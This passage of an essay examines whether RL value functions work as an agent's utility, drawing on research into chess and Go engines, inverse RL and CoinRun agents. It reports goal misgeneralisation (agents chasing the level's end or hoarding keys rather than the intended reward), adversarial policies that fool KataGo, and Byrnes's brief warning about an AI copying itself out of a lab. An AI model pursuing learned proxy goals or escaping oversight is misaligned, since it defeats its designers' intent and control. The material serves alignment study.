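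Shaping also explains why one quantity related to V is safe to use as a reward. When Φ equals V*, an action's average shaped reward is its optimal advantage, which here is 0 for opening and −0.1 for waiting. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies reward models that learn this advantage from people's comparisons. Using the exact advantage as a reward preserves the optimal policy, but Marklund and colleagues report that the same study found agents did poorly in a set of episodic tasks when the learned reward only approximated the advantage.

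### Many rewards for one policy

Perhaps we could settle which values are the agent's own by watching what it does. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that behaviour in a single environment cannot settle this. They consider agents that receive a bonus for keeping their choices random (entropy regularisation), so that every action has some chance. Take any such policy π and any function v of the states. There is exactly one reward that makes π optimal and v its value function:

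f(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)],

where λ is the weight of the bonus and E averages over the possible next states.

Suppose an agent opens the chest 90% of the time, with λ = 1, and we set the value of the end state at 0. If holding the key has a value of 30, the formula gives a reward of 29.89 for opening and 0.70 for waiting. If it has a value of −5, the rewards are −5.11 and −2.80. The agent behaves identically in both cases, but in the first it opens the chest for the reward, and in the second it accepts the penalty for opening to avoid a penalty of 2.80 for each step it waits.

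With n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards to find, but the policy provides only n × (k − 1) independent numbers because the action probabilities in each state sum to 1. This leaves the rewards ambiguous by one unknown per state. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) resolves the ambiguity by choosing the reward function that is smallest in a least-squares sense. This gives a definite answer, but the choice is a convention and isn't based on anything learned about the agent.

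Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, argue that such ambiguity is harmless if all the candidate rewards lead to the same result in the intended application. An engineer who only wants a good policy in the same environment can use either of the rewards above, but the difference matters to someone who wants to know what the agent will do elsewhere. If the two agents cared only about the immediate reward (γ = 0), the first would open the chest practically every time and the second only 9% of the time. Cao and colleagues use this kind of difference to recover the reward, up to a constant, from behaviour under two discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. Their method assumes that the agent acts optimally for the same reward in both settings. If a network trained on one task goes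 astray in the next, that assumption fails in the case where we would want to use the method.

### Value as expected utility

So far I have held V to Savage's standard, on which utilities must be free of beliefs. Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied axioms, has no such requirement, and it offers the best case for calling V a utility. Jeffrey does not divide the world into states, acts and outcomes. "It rains" and "I take the umbrella" are both events, and each event has a probability P and a desirability D. If A and B cannot both happen, then

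D(A or B) = [P(A)D(A) + P(B)D(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

The desirability of an event is an average over the ways it could come about. In Bolker's version, we can always divide those ways further, so we never reach final outcomes with utilities of their own, and every utility is an expected utility.

Value functions have the same form. For the robot at the fork in the corridor, going right had a Q of 4.5 and going left a Q of 2, and with equal probabilities V was their average, 3.25. We can read this as the desirability of the event "I am at the fork", averaged over its two possible continuations. On this reading, a converged value function gives the expected utility of ending up in each situation. V's dependence on the policy is no longer a defect, because the agent's own future choices are just more events with probabilities.

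I think this reading is legitimate, but it needs a correction. "I have opened the chest" should be as desirable as anything in the agent's world, yet V is 0 in the state that follows. To turn V into a desirability, we have to add the reward the agent has already collected and discount V back to the start of the episode. In a game that gives reward only at the end, without discounting, there is nothing to add until the game is over, and V fits Jeffrey's theory very well. But in a task with rewards along the way, the critic's output alone is not the desirability of a state together with the history that led to it.

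The reading also makes V less useful for defining alignment. Suppose a user and an AI system both want the chest open and care about nothing else. The user thinks the lock works, and the system thinks it has an even chance of jamming. If they were offered a certain reward of 0.7 in place of the key, the user would keep the key, expecting 1 from it, and the system would give it up, expecting only 0.5. By Jiang's definition, which requires the system to keep the person's order of preference, the system is misaligned. But the two disagree only about whether the lock works, and inspecting it could resolve that. A measure of alignment meant to detect different aims has to separate them from different beliefs. Jeffrey's theory makes this hard because, as Bolker proved, the same preferences can generally fit more than one pair of probabilities and desirabilities.

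### Value in an agent that plans

Steven Byrnes, in *Reward Function Design*, defends a related view based on what the value function does. He considers an agent that both learns from reward and plans. He thinks the human brain works this way, but describes AI of this kind as not yet invented. The agent imagines a plan, predicts where it will lead, and uses its learned value function to judge whether the plan is good. Reward arrives only after the agent has acted, and corrects the value function for next time. So when the agent chooses, the value function, rather than the reward, plays the role we expect of a utility.

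Byrnes's example is a highly addictive drug. The brain's reward function would respond strongly to it, but many people avoid taking it because they don't want to become addicted. Their learned value function rates the plan as bad, and that rating determines what they do. Some people with an addiction even take medicines that change how rewarding the drug is, in effect editing the reward function to match the value function. Byrnes also uses the example to warn that if an AI system plans to copy itself out of a laboratory, correcting it after it has done so is too late.

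This claim about use seems right for such an agent, but it leaves open what kind of number the planner is using. A planner that could foresee every reward to the end of a plan could add them up and would need no value function. In practice, a planner has to predict the rewards, which may depend on something as uncertain as whether a person will be pleased, and it has to stop looking ahead at some point. So it needs an estimate of the reward at each step and an estimate of what will follow the last step it imagines. The lookahead at the chest used both. If we call the whole score "the value function", it does look like a utility for plans. But the per-step estimate is the part that concerns the agent's ends, and an agent that confuses it with the estimate of what follows may keep the key for ever.

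Even a perfectly trained value function should not equal the reward function, because it also counts later rewards. A correct value function satisfies the Bellman equation, V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)], which says that the value of a state is the expected next reward plus the discounted value of what follows. An estimate that is close to correct on average may not be good enough for a planner, because a search through many plans tends to find the ones that the estimate overrates, so a few very large errors could matter more than many small ones.

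In a bolder form of the idea, human preferences are themselves the output of a critic. Neuroscientists often model the brain's dopamine system as a critic because it learns to respond to a signal that predicts food and stops responding to the food itself once the animal expects it. If the same system also scores abstract goals such as freedom, an AI system built the same way would have one part with a readable number for each of its goals. Engineers might be able to align it by raising the number for a goal such as helping people.

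Heroin is a problem for this view because it would strongly excite the reward system of almost anyone who took it, yet people who have never tried it mostly don't want it. Their aversion may lie in the actor's habits and plans, in which case someone who extracted only the critic would not find it. A defender can reply that when people think ahead, the critic also gives a very low score to the thought of withdrawal and a ruined life. This reply works if we distinguish the reward signal from the learned estimate, as Byrnes does, because the estimate can be low for a drug that would be highly rewarding. It works less well for habits, which people follow without thinking ahead.

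Another difficulty is that a critic able to score any thought could reward daydreaming about freedom. It would have to learn the difference between imagining something and bringing it about, which an animal may learn from going hungry after an idle afternoon. A critic may also assign a high value to some behaviour only because it leads the learner to something better. Shaping rewards work this way, and as we saw, they can change every value in the critic except those at end states without changing the best policy.

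*Evidentialism about Reward* (De Font-Reaulx, 2026) keeps much of Byrnes's picture but separates the quantities more carefully. This philosophical paper proposes that reward signals are evidence about something else, which it calls basic value, much as signals from the retina are evidence about distance. An agent that stimulated its own reward signal would be giving itself misleading evidence. On this account, the mind aims at basic value, and its value representations estimate how much of it to expect in the long run. The estimates converge on the right answer if the signal is unbiased, but not if it is systematically misleading, as when sweetness is used as a proxy for healthy food. The learned value function guides behaviour, as Byrnes says, but it is still an expectation of something distinct from itself. If anything in this account is a utility in Savage's sense, it is basic value.

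### A ranking of actions

Opening the chest remained better than waiting by 0.1 under every change of potential. This gap is a difference in advantage, which is the part of the value function that we can still use to predict what the agent will choose. The advantage ranks the actions available in one state, given the dynamics, the discount and the policy the agent will follow afterwards. We can't use it to determine whether the agent would prefer this state to another.

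Exact Q-values contain somewhat more. If we also know the dynamics and the discount, we can subtract the discounted value of the next state from each action's Q to recover its average reward. This gives 1 − 0.9 × 0 = 1 for opening and 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 for waiting. The result is the average of the reward the critic was trained on, including any shaping. The optimal advantage alone determines less. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that it fixes the reward only up to potential shaping and shifts of reward between an action's possible results that leave the average unchanged. Q-values can't reveal those shifts either.

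Suppose the chest contains either gold or silver, with equal probability, and the episode ends either way. One agent gets a reward of 2 for gold and 0 for silver, and another gets 1 for either. Both have a Q of 1 for opening the chest, and both would take a certain 1.2 instead. Now let the chance of gold rise to 90%. Once they have learned the new odds, the first agent expects 1.8 from the chest and opens it, while the second still takes the 1.2. We could have predicted this difference from their utilities for gold and silver, but not from their original Q-values, which were identical.

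## Does an AlphaZero-style engine pursue what its value network scores?

An AlphaZero-style engine is the most promising place to look for a value estimate that works as a utility. In chess the only reward is the result of the game, so the value is close to an expected utility, although it is still a forecast. These engines also use the value head throughout every game, whereas a PPO agent can drop its critic after training. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero searched about 80,000 chess positions a second in its matches. The value head clearly influences the choice of move, but the engine need not choose the moves that the value head scores highest.

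### From value to move

The engine uses the value head inside a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts at the current position, follows moves already in the tree, and stops at the first position that the network has not yet evaluated. At each position along the way, it takes the move with the highest

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

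Q is the average value of the positions evaluated so far below the move. P is the prior, the probability that the policy head gives the move. Earlier simulations took the move n times, out of N for all moves in the position, and c sets the weight of the prior. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) gives this rule with c = 1.1 for KataGo, an open-source Go program. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes the same rule in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine modelled on AlphaZero, where c grows slowly with the number of simulations.

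When a simulation reaches a new position, the network supplies priors for the moves there and a value for the position, which the search passes back up the tree. Suppose a simulation plays move B and a reply by the opponent, reaching a new position where it is our turn. Leela's value head gives a 50% chance of a win, 30% of a draw and 20% of a loss, and the search subtracts the loss probability from the win probability to get 0.3. This counts as −0.3 for the opponent's reply and 0.3 for B, because each move is scored from the perspective of the player who makes it. If four earlier simulations through B averaged 0.2, B's Q rises to 0.22. When a simulation reaches checkmate or a draw by rule, the search uses the exact result instead of the network's value.

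After the last simulation, the engine normally plays the move it chose in the most simulations. This is usually also the move with the highest Q, since the search favors high-Q moves, but the two can differ.

To see how much depends on the prior, let c be 1.5. Move B has a prior of 0.8 and its Q stays at 0.2. Move A has a prior of only 0.01, and no simulation has tried it yet. An untried move has no average, so the engine has to assume a starting value, here 0. If we ignore all other moves, then after N simulations, all of them through B, the two scores are

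A: 0.015 × √N

B: 0.2 + 1.2 × √N / (1 + N).

A's score first exceeds B's after 318 simulations. Until then, the network has not evaluated the position after A, so the value it would assign has no effect on the search. If A's prior were 0.1 instead, the search would try A after 13 simulations.

Now suppose A turns out to be excellent and has a value of 0.9 from then on. Every further simulation selects A, but B starts 318 simulations ahead. If the engine has to move after 600 simulations, it plays B, although its averages are 0.9 for A and 0.2 for B. A takes the lead only at simulation 637.

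A low first evaluation can delay a good move for much longer. If the network first gives the position after A a value of −0.3, the search needs about 4,760 simulations before it tries A again, even if one more step would have revealed a win. Wu noticed this problem in KataGo's training, which adds random noise to the priors so that the search sometimes tries unlikely moves. A good move found this way could get a negative evaluation and then no further simulations. Wu therefore gives each move that the search has tried at the root a minimum of √(2PN) simulations. With a prior of 0.05 and 600 simulations, the minimum is between 7 and 8. Wu excludes the extra simulations that prove useless when training the policy head on the search results.

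The result also depends on the starting value given to untried moves, which KataGo sets a little below the value of the current position. In the example it would be about 0.02, and the search would try A after 279 simulations. In Leela's training games, the search treats every untried move in the current position as a certain win, so it tries each at least once. In ordinary play Leela uses a lower starting value and may never try a move with a tiny prior. An engine of this kind therefore pursues a high value only among the moves that its prior leads it to examine.

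### Choosing by value alone

A program can choose moves using only the value head, without the prior. It evaluates the position after each legal move and plays the move leading to the position that the value head scores worst for the opponent. This player passes the fit test by construction. It would also find move A at once, but it would have to evaluate every legal move, about 30 in a typical chess position.

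In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran a tournament that compared such players with the same networks' policy heads and with the full search. They rated each player on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means an expected score of about 76%.

| Player | AlphaZero | Leela Chess Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Policy head alone | 1777 | 2292 |
| Value head alone, one move ahead | 1992 | 2418 |
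| Both heads, with 400 simulations | 2470 | 2858 |

The value head alone was stronger than the policy head alone in both programs, and it also solved more chess puzzles (in AlphaZero, 82.0% against 56.1%). The full engines, which are what people use, were far stronger than either. They follow the value head's ranking of the next positions less closely than the value head alone does, because their search looks further ahead and often overturns that ranking.

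The comparison isn't a clean test of whether the engine uses its value network, because playing from the policy head alone removes both the value and the search. A cleaner test would keep the search and alter the values it receives. We can still predict the direction of the effect from the selection rule, since raising the values of positions below a move raises that move's Q, and the search then gives the move more simulations.

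Ruoss and colleagues also trained their own networks to predict the chance of winning after each move, as estimated by Stockfish, a strong conventional engine. Their player takes the move with the highest prediction. The largest version reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but in completely won positions it sometimes made moves that brought it no closer to checkmate.

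In one game, a smaller version could have forced checkmate in three moves but chose a move that forced it in five. Both moves had a winning chance of 100% in the training data, so the data didn't favor the faster one. On the next turn, the network could switch to another winning plan. Each choice agreed with the values, but longer games left more chances for a mistake, and the network sometimes drew or lost. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by consulting Stockfish whenever the top five moves all had predicted winning chances above 99%.

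This failure happens because a value depends on a policy. Stockfish's 100% is a forecast for a player who will finish the game. The network's own player may not, so its true chance of winning from the same position is lower. A discount factor of 0.99 per move would help separate the two moves, because mate in three would be worth about 97% and mate in five about 95%. Leela has a separate output that predicts how many moves remain, and its search can add a small bonus for shorter wins. With that bonus on, the engine maximises something slightly different from what the value head predicts.

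An engine can also make aimless moves that do not affect the result. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells on a board, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Some empty cells are "dead", meaning that filling them cannot affect who wins. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde et al., 2022) found that a fully trained AlphaZero-style Hex player still filled dead cells in about a quarter of the tests. The paper suggests that the player has no reason to avoid a wasted move that leaves the result unchanged. We should expect such moves from a player whose utility counts only the result, though they might make an observer doubt that it is trying to win.

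### Where the utility is written down

Leela's value head outputs separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, which makes it easy to distinguish its forecasts from the utilities assigned to those results. Suppose the search is comparing a position with a 30% chance of a win, 60% of a draw and 10% of a loss to one with chances of 45%, 20% and 35%. Leela usually counts a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, so the first position scores 0.2 and the second 0.1. Now suppose that the player must win this game to win a tournament, so a draw is as bad as a loss. Changing the utility of a draw to −1, with the same forecasts, gives scores of −0.4 and −0.1, so the second position is now better.

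AlphaZero's value head outputs a single number, such as 0.2 or 0.1, that already combines the utilities of the possible outcomes with their probabilities. That number strictly fails the type test, but the rule for scoring finished games, which people chose before training, passes.

KataGo has a more elaborate rule. Its search averages a utility that Wu wrote by hand, which is 1 for a win or −1 for a loss, plus a smaller amount that depends on the final margin in points. This amount levels off for large margins, so the program has little reason to gamble for an enormous win. The network forecasts the probability of winning, the expected margin and its standard deviation. Setting the margin's weight to zero would change the program's preferences between narrow and wide wins without changing the network. Most of KataGo's U_A is therefore written in its code.

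Even this utility depends partly on beliefs. At the start of each search, KataGo centres the margin term on the score its network currently predicts, so a ten-point improvement counts for more near that score than far from it. KataGo's preferences among margins can therefore change from one move to the next as the prediction changes, although its preference for winning stays fixed.

### What the probes found

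Before researchers studied conflicts between the heads, they asked what the value function had learned. McGrath and colleagues approached this in 2021 by trying to predict AlphaZero's value output v from a few quantities that chess players already use. They fitted the formula

v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b),

where each c is a quantity such as the difference in the number of rooks, each w is its fitted weight, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. They repeated the fit with versions of the network saved at different points in training. With piece counts alone, the weights settled near the conventional values of the pieces after about 128,000 training steps. With broader concepts from Stockfish, material was the first to matter, at around 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed from about 32,000.

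Material is only a means of winning, like the queen in Van Roy's example, so these weights shouldn't be read as a list of things that AlphaZero wants. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, compared games between successive versions and noticed that the version from 64,000 steps made long-term sacrifices of material for an attack.

McGrath and colleagues also fitted linear probes to the network's internal activations, to see which concepts they could recover at each layer. In later training, a probe could explain more than 75% of the variance in Stockfish's overall score for a position from the tenth layer onwards. Among the positions with the largest errors, the probe rated 12 better for White than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation of a position doesn't need to include such a capture because its search will find it, but AlphaZero's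 network seems to do some of this look-ahead within its own assessment of the position.

Such a probe finds only a correlation, so it cannot establish that the network uses the concept. The probe may have detected something else that accompanies the concept. McGrath and colleagues considered testing this by altering the activations, but warned that the altered network might behave incoherently.

Lovering and colleagues came closer to testing whether a Hex program uses a concept, by combining probes with positions in which the program had to apply the concept to win. One such concept is the bridge, a pair of a player's pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player can connect the pieces by filling the other. Across 21 saved versions, the program began to pass these tests before the probes found clear traces of the concepts in its network. The search seems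 to have found the concepts before the network learned them. Inspecting only the network at that stage would have missed part of what determined the program's moves.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) drew on both AlphaZero's network and its search tree, since each contributes to the choice of move. They looked for concepts that were absent from human games and that another AI system could learn from examples. They then showed examples to four leading grandmasters, who went on to find AlphaZero's moves more often. In one position, most players would capture a pawn with the rook and continue their attack on the king's side, but AlphaZero retreated its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. Such ideas are useful to chess players, but they are again means of winning, and we learn more from them about how the program forecasts and plans than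 about its utility.

### The forgotten puzzles

Leela's network has 15 layers, which feed both the policy head and the value head. Sandmann and colleagues studied it with the logit lens, a technique that passes an earlier layer's activations directly to the policy head, skipping the later layers. In many puzzles with one clearly best move, that move ranked first at an earlier layer but not in the final output. The researchers call these forgotten puzzles.

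They collected 8,648 of them, along with 23,601 similar puzzles that the network solved. To rule out lucky guesses, they required the network, once given the correct first move, to also assign more than 50% to each of the player's later moves in the solution. Most of the forgotten solutions were sacrifices, and 45.6% of the puzzles ended in checkmate. In 68.3% of cases the network replaced the solution with a quiet move, neither a capture nor a check.

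The network's look-ahead still seemed to work in the puzzles it got wrong. A probe could read the third move of the solution from the activations with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Cutting a single internal connection that carries information about the third move often made the correct first move less likely. But the late layers increasingly favoured safe positions over attacking ones.

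The policy and value heads appear to conflict on the forgotten puzzles. In 97.0% of them, the value head estimated a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the policy head's choice. A program that used only the policy head would therefore fail the fit test on nearly all of these puzzles, because its value head ranks a different move higher.

But in this comparison, the policy head had only the puzzle position, while the value head evaluated the positions one move later. When both evaluated the puzzle position, their outputs were consistent. The value head gave the player an average winning chance of 21.6% in forgotten puzzles and 63.0% in solved ones. Its estimate for the forgotten puzzles rose to 75.6% only after the correct move.

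Sandmann and colleagues explained the low first estimate with the Bellman equation, which here requires the winning chance before a move to equal the average winning chance after it, weighted by the policy's probabilities. For the forgotten puzzles this average was 23.0%, close to the 21.6% that the value head gave directly. The value head's estimate was low because the policy head gave the correct move an average probability of only 16.9%, although the chance of winning after it was 75.7%. The correct move contributed 0.169 × 75.7, or 12.8 percentage points, more than half of the total.

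Judged against the full engine, with search, both heads were wrong. The value head learned from games in which the engine searched before each move, and such a search finds the solution in 99.4% of the forgotten puzzles. An accurate forecast for the full engine should therefore have been close to the 75.6% that the value head gave after the correct move. The layers that the two heads share may have caused the same mistake in both.

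The 97.0% also doesn't measure how often the heads would disagree in ordinary play, because the researchers selected puzzles that the policy head had got wrong. The policy head found the full solution to 88.6% of the puzzles in a general set of 10,000.

Sandmann and colleagues tested whether a preference for safety caused the errors by changing the network's activations. They calculated which direction in the activations would make the policy give more weight to reducing the opponent's threats, then shifted the activations after one of the last layers in the opposite direction. With a setting chosen on the general puzzles, this recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles outside that set. On the general puzzles, it added 519 solutions and lost 129. Shifts in random directions helped much less.

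This is good evidence that a learned leaning towards safe play contributes to the errors. It is not a use test of the value head, because the altered activations feed both heads and the researchers measured the policy head's moves without search. The results also don't mean that the network has a separate goal of safety. When the researchers ran these puzzles through the search that generates Leela's training data, the correct move received 93.1% of the simulations on average, so training would have taught the policy head to play it. A habit that works in most positions probably carried over to a few where it does harm.

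The researchers then ran the complete engine with search, once with its usual prior and once with the prior obtained by applying the logit lens to the second-to-last layer. They left the value head unchanged. The table gives the share of forgotten puzzles in which the engine played the correct first move.

| Positions searched | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual prior | 0.0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
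| Prior from the second-to-last layer | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% |

When the engine searches only one position, it plays the move its policy head rates highest, so with the usual prior it solves none of the puzzles. As the search grows, the value head's high estimates after the correct move lead to more simulations of that move, and the engine almost always switches to it. The two rows show the example with moves A and B in a real engine. Both use the same value head, but with eight positions to search, in more than a fifth of the puzzles the prior determines whether the engine finds the win.

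The few remaining errors support the same conclusion. The training search failed to favour the solution in 49 puzzles, although Stockfish confirmed that all 49 solutions win. In most of these, the value head wrongly rated the position after the correct move as lost, and the search ran few simulations on it. A good value estimate can therefore correct a wrong prior, but if the value estimate is also wrong, the engine may never examine the winning line closely enough to find the win.

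### Confident and wrong

An opponent can cause such errors on purpose. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained programs to exploit KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Without playing good Go, these attackers won more than 97% of games against KataGo at settings where it normally plays far better than any human. In one attack, the attacker lets KataGo form a large ring of stones, slowly surrounds it, and captures the whole group. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances stays high until shortly before the capture, when it is too late to save the stones.

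KataGo still uses its search and value estimates to choose moves in these games, so the estimates pass the use test even though they fail to predict the result. If the value head were KataGo's utility function, KataGo would have high utility for most of a game that it goes on to lose. It is more natural to treat winning as KataGo's goal and the value head's output as a badly wrong estimate of its chances.

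When a simulation in KataGo's search goes far enough to reach the loss of the stones, the lower values there pull down the averages of the moves that led to it, and the engine turns to other moves. If its only aim were a high output from its network, it would have no reason to give up a position that the network scores highly. At the end of the game, the rules of Go determine the score, whatever the network estimated. The rule that scores the result is therefore a better candidate for the engine's utility than the value head, which the engine uses as a replaceable estimate of that result. In the attack, the search does not reach the capture in time, so the engine continues to act on the estimate.

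## Does an actor-critic agent act on what its critic values?

In a chess engine, the search uses the value head's estimates to choose every move. A PPO agent acts without its critic after training, so the critic fails the use test by design. It could still pass the fit test if the actor has learned to choose what the critic ranks highest. Engineers could then keep the critic after training and use it to infer the agent's aims.

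### How actor and critic can come apart

The critic learns to predict returns and the actor learns to choose actions, and these tasks require different information. In a game where an agent runs right towards a coin worth 10, with a discount factor of 0.99, the correct value is about 3.7 when the coin is 100 steps away, 6.1 when it is 50 steps away and 10 when the next step will collect it. The critic has to estimate the distance to keep its error small. The best action is always to run right, so the actor can play perfectly without any information about where the coin is.

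Both networks also learn only from states that the agent visits during training. In a new kind of state, training has neither corrected the critic's estimates nor pushed the actor towards higher ones, so each network's output depends on how it generalises from its own training.

How much of the critic's error passes to the actor depends on a setting called λ. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) gives the formula that PPO agents usually use. It starts from the one-step surprise

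δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

and adds up the surprises that follow, with shrinking weights:

A_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

At λ = 0 the advantage depends on a single reward and two of the critic's estimates. At λ = 1 the intermediate estimates cancel, leaving the observed return minus V(s_t), so a bad critic adds noise without changing the average direction of the actor's updates. Lower values of λ reduce the noise but add bias, and the 2015 paper warns that bias can lead the actor to a poor solution even with unlimited data. An actor may therefore pick up some of its critic's mistakes in training, though at λ = 1 there is no systematic pressure on it to do so.

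### The coin, the wall and the right-hand side

Langosco and colleagues found a clear case of such a split in the video game CoinRun. In training, the agent started on the left of each level and had to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which always lay at the far right, next to a wall. Touching the coin gave a reward of 10, the only reward in the game, and ended the episode. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result.

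They then examined the critic by comparing its average output on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The critic's output was much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else, and a map of the pixels that most affected that output highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin.

The designers had rewarded the agent for getting the coin, but the critic gave its highest values to the wall. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked at around step 35, when the agent stood just left of the wall. To test whether the actor had the same target, the researchers made the wall permeable. If it did, the agent should have stopped at the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right.

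One objection to this reading is that a high value is a forecast of reward. As with the key and the chest, it is not in itself a reason to stay put. In training, an agent that reached the wall was about to touch the coin, so a high estimate there may just have predicted the reward for carrying on, which is compatible with the agent going through the wall once.

The agent's next move is harder to reconcile with the critic's values. Suppose the critic's estimate is 9 at the wall and 4 beyond it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the step through the wall has an advantage of 0 + 0.99 × 4 − 9 = −5.04, and the step back has an advantage of 0 + 0.99 × 9 − 4 = +4.91. An agent that looked one step ahead with these values would turn back immediately. Further training would have made the rightward step less likely because its advantage is negative. But training had ended, so the critic no longer affected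 the actor.

Anyone who had taken the critic's output as the agent's utility would have predicted the wrong behaviour. Langosco and colleagues add that, conversely, a critic might learn the true value function while its actor pursues something else. Someone inspecting that critic would be falsely reassured about the actor's goal.

### A goal or a habit?

"Going right" could be a goal or a habit of pressing one key and jumping when something is in the way. Langosco and colleagues compared agent and device descriptions numerically only in their small grid, so their comparison doesn't show which description fits the CoinRun agent better. The habit is a short rule and would predict most of what the agent did. A level in which the agent had to go left for a while to get further right would distinguish the two, because an agent with only the habit would get stuck instead of taking the detour.

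The same researchers' maze experiment is stronger evidence of a goal. They trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, in a maze that changed from episode to episode. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. A habit of moving in one direction would not have got it there, because the path through an unfamiliar maze turns in many directions.

In a third game, the agent collected keys to open chests, and only opening a chest gave a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen.

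An accurate value function would assign no value to a spare key. The agent's behaviour looks like the confusion of means with ends that Marklund and colleagues described, except that here the reward was correct and the confusion arose in what the agent learned. Langosco and colleagues didn't report the critic's estimates for this game, so we don't know whether the critic also overrated spare keys.

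### What the two networks represent

There is also evidence beyond CoinRun that actors and critics specialise. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Garcin, McInroe and colleagues compared agents whose actor and critic shared most of a network with agents that had two separate networks. They trained PPO and two related algorithms on Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun. They then used mutual information to estimate how much each network's internal features reveal about various facts about the game. The table gives the results for PPO with separate networks, relative to PPO with a shared network.

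| What the features reveal | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The return still to come | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one observation to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two observations were consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The separate actor kept information about actions but lost nearly all information about how one moment leads to the next. The critic changed in the opposite way, and its features also contained more information about the particular level.

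Garcin and colleagues explain the difference with an assembly line. An agent accepts or rejects one part at a time, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective part. The actor's features need only two states, "accept" and "reject". The critic's features need a state for every possible value, and the value depends on how many parts are left. That number doesn't help the agent tell whether the current part is defective, so an actor that had only the critic's ideal features could do no better than reject every part.

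Surprisingly, the table shows that the actor's features contained 37% more information about the return, although the two networks no longer shared any weights and only the advantages connected them. Garcin and colleagues favour the explanation that the critic steered the actor into situations where more of this information was available, rather than that the actor became better at extracting it, because the amount available in the observations rose while the fraction extracted barely changed. A critic can therefore influence where an agent goes during training, though they found that this influence generally made performance worse.

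*Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) proves that even perfect information about value can be insufficient for choosing actions. The paper studies two-level agents, in which a planner proposes a subgoal and passes a compressed code for it to a controller, which picks the actions to reach it. Earlier designers had trained that code to predict values.

In the simplest example, an agent on a number line moves one step left or right and receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches its goal. With a discount factor of 0.9, a goal three steps away has a value of −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = −2.71, whichever side it is on. A code that contains only the distance is therefore enough to compute the value exactly, but a controller that receives only this code and its own position cannot tell whether the goal is to the left or right.

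In general, they split the gap between the best policy and the learned one into two parts:

gap = modelling error + I(A; G | S, Z).

The second term is the information that the goal G gives about the right action A beyond what the state S and code Z already give. If the goal is equally likely to be on either side, this term is one bit, and training cannot reduce it. An agent that looks one step ahead can find the right action by comparing values, which a bare actor doesn't do, because a step in the right direction raises the value to −1.90 and a step in the wrong direction lowers it to −3.44.

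To test whether this matters in practice, Hyeon and colleagues gave controllers perfect subgoals in simulated cube tasks, which ruled out planning errors. Controllers with a value-trained code succeeded much less often than those whose code was trained with the actor. Along the best paths, the value estimates rose towards the goal in a high proportion of comparisons, so inaccurate values did not cause the difference. The experiment explains how an actor and an accurate critic can end up relying on different facts, but because it concerns features, it doesn't show which goals a trained actor has.

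### A critic that lowers its estimate for tools

A more recent experiment shows that a critic would be a misleading list of an agent's likes and dislikes. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, 2026) trained a PPO agent in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it reaches each of 22 achievements, such as making a pickaxe or collecting a diamond, and gains or loses 0.1 when its health changes.

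The researchers froze the network after 10 billion training steps and recorded 10,000 new episodes. They then changed only one or two features of a recorded state and checked whether the critic's estimates ranked the states as a knowledgeable player would expect. The last column of the table gives the success rate of a critic that ordered the states at random.

| Expected result | Cases | Success | Random |
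|---|---|---|---|
| A diamond in view with an iron pickaxe in hand has the highest value of the four combinations | 3,483 | 95.61% | 25% |
| Iron in view with a stone pickaxe in hand has the highest value of the four combinations | 6,567 | 87.67% | 25% |
| A ripe plant has a higher value than an unripe one | 1,883 | 99.31% | 50% |
| A late-game inventory lowers the value of both an early and a late scene | 10,000 | 89.1% | 25% |

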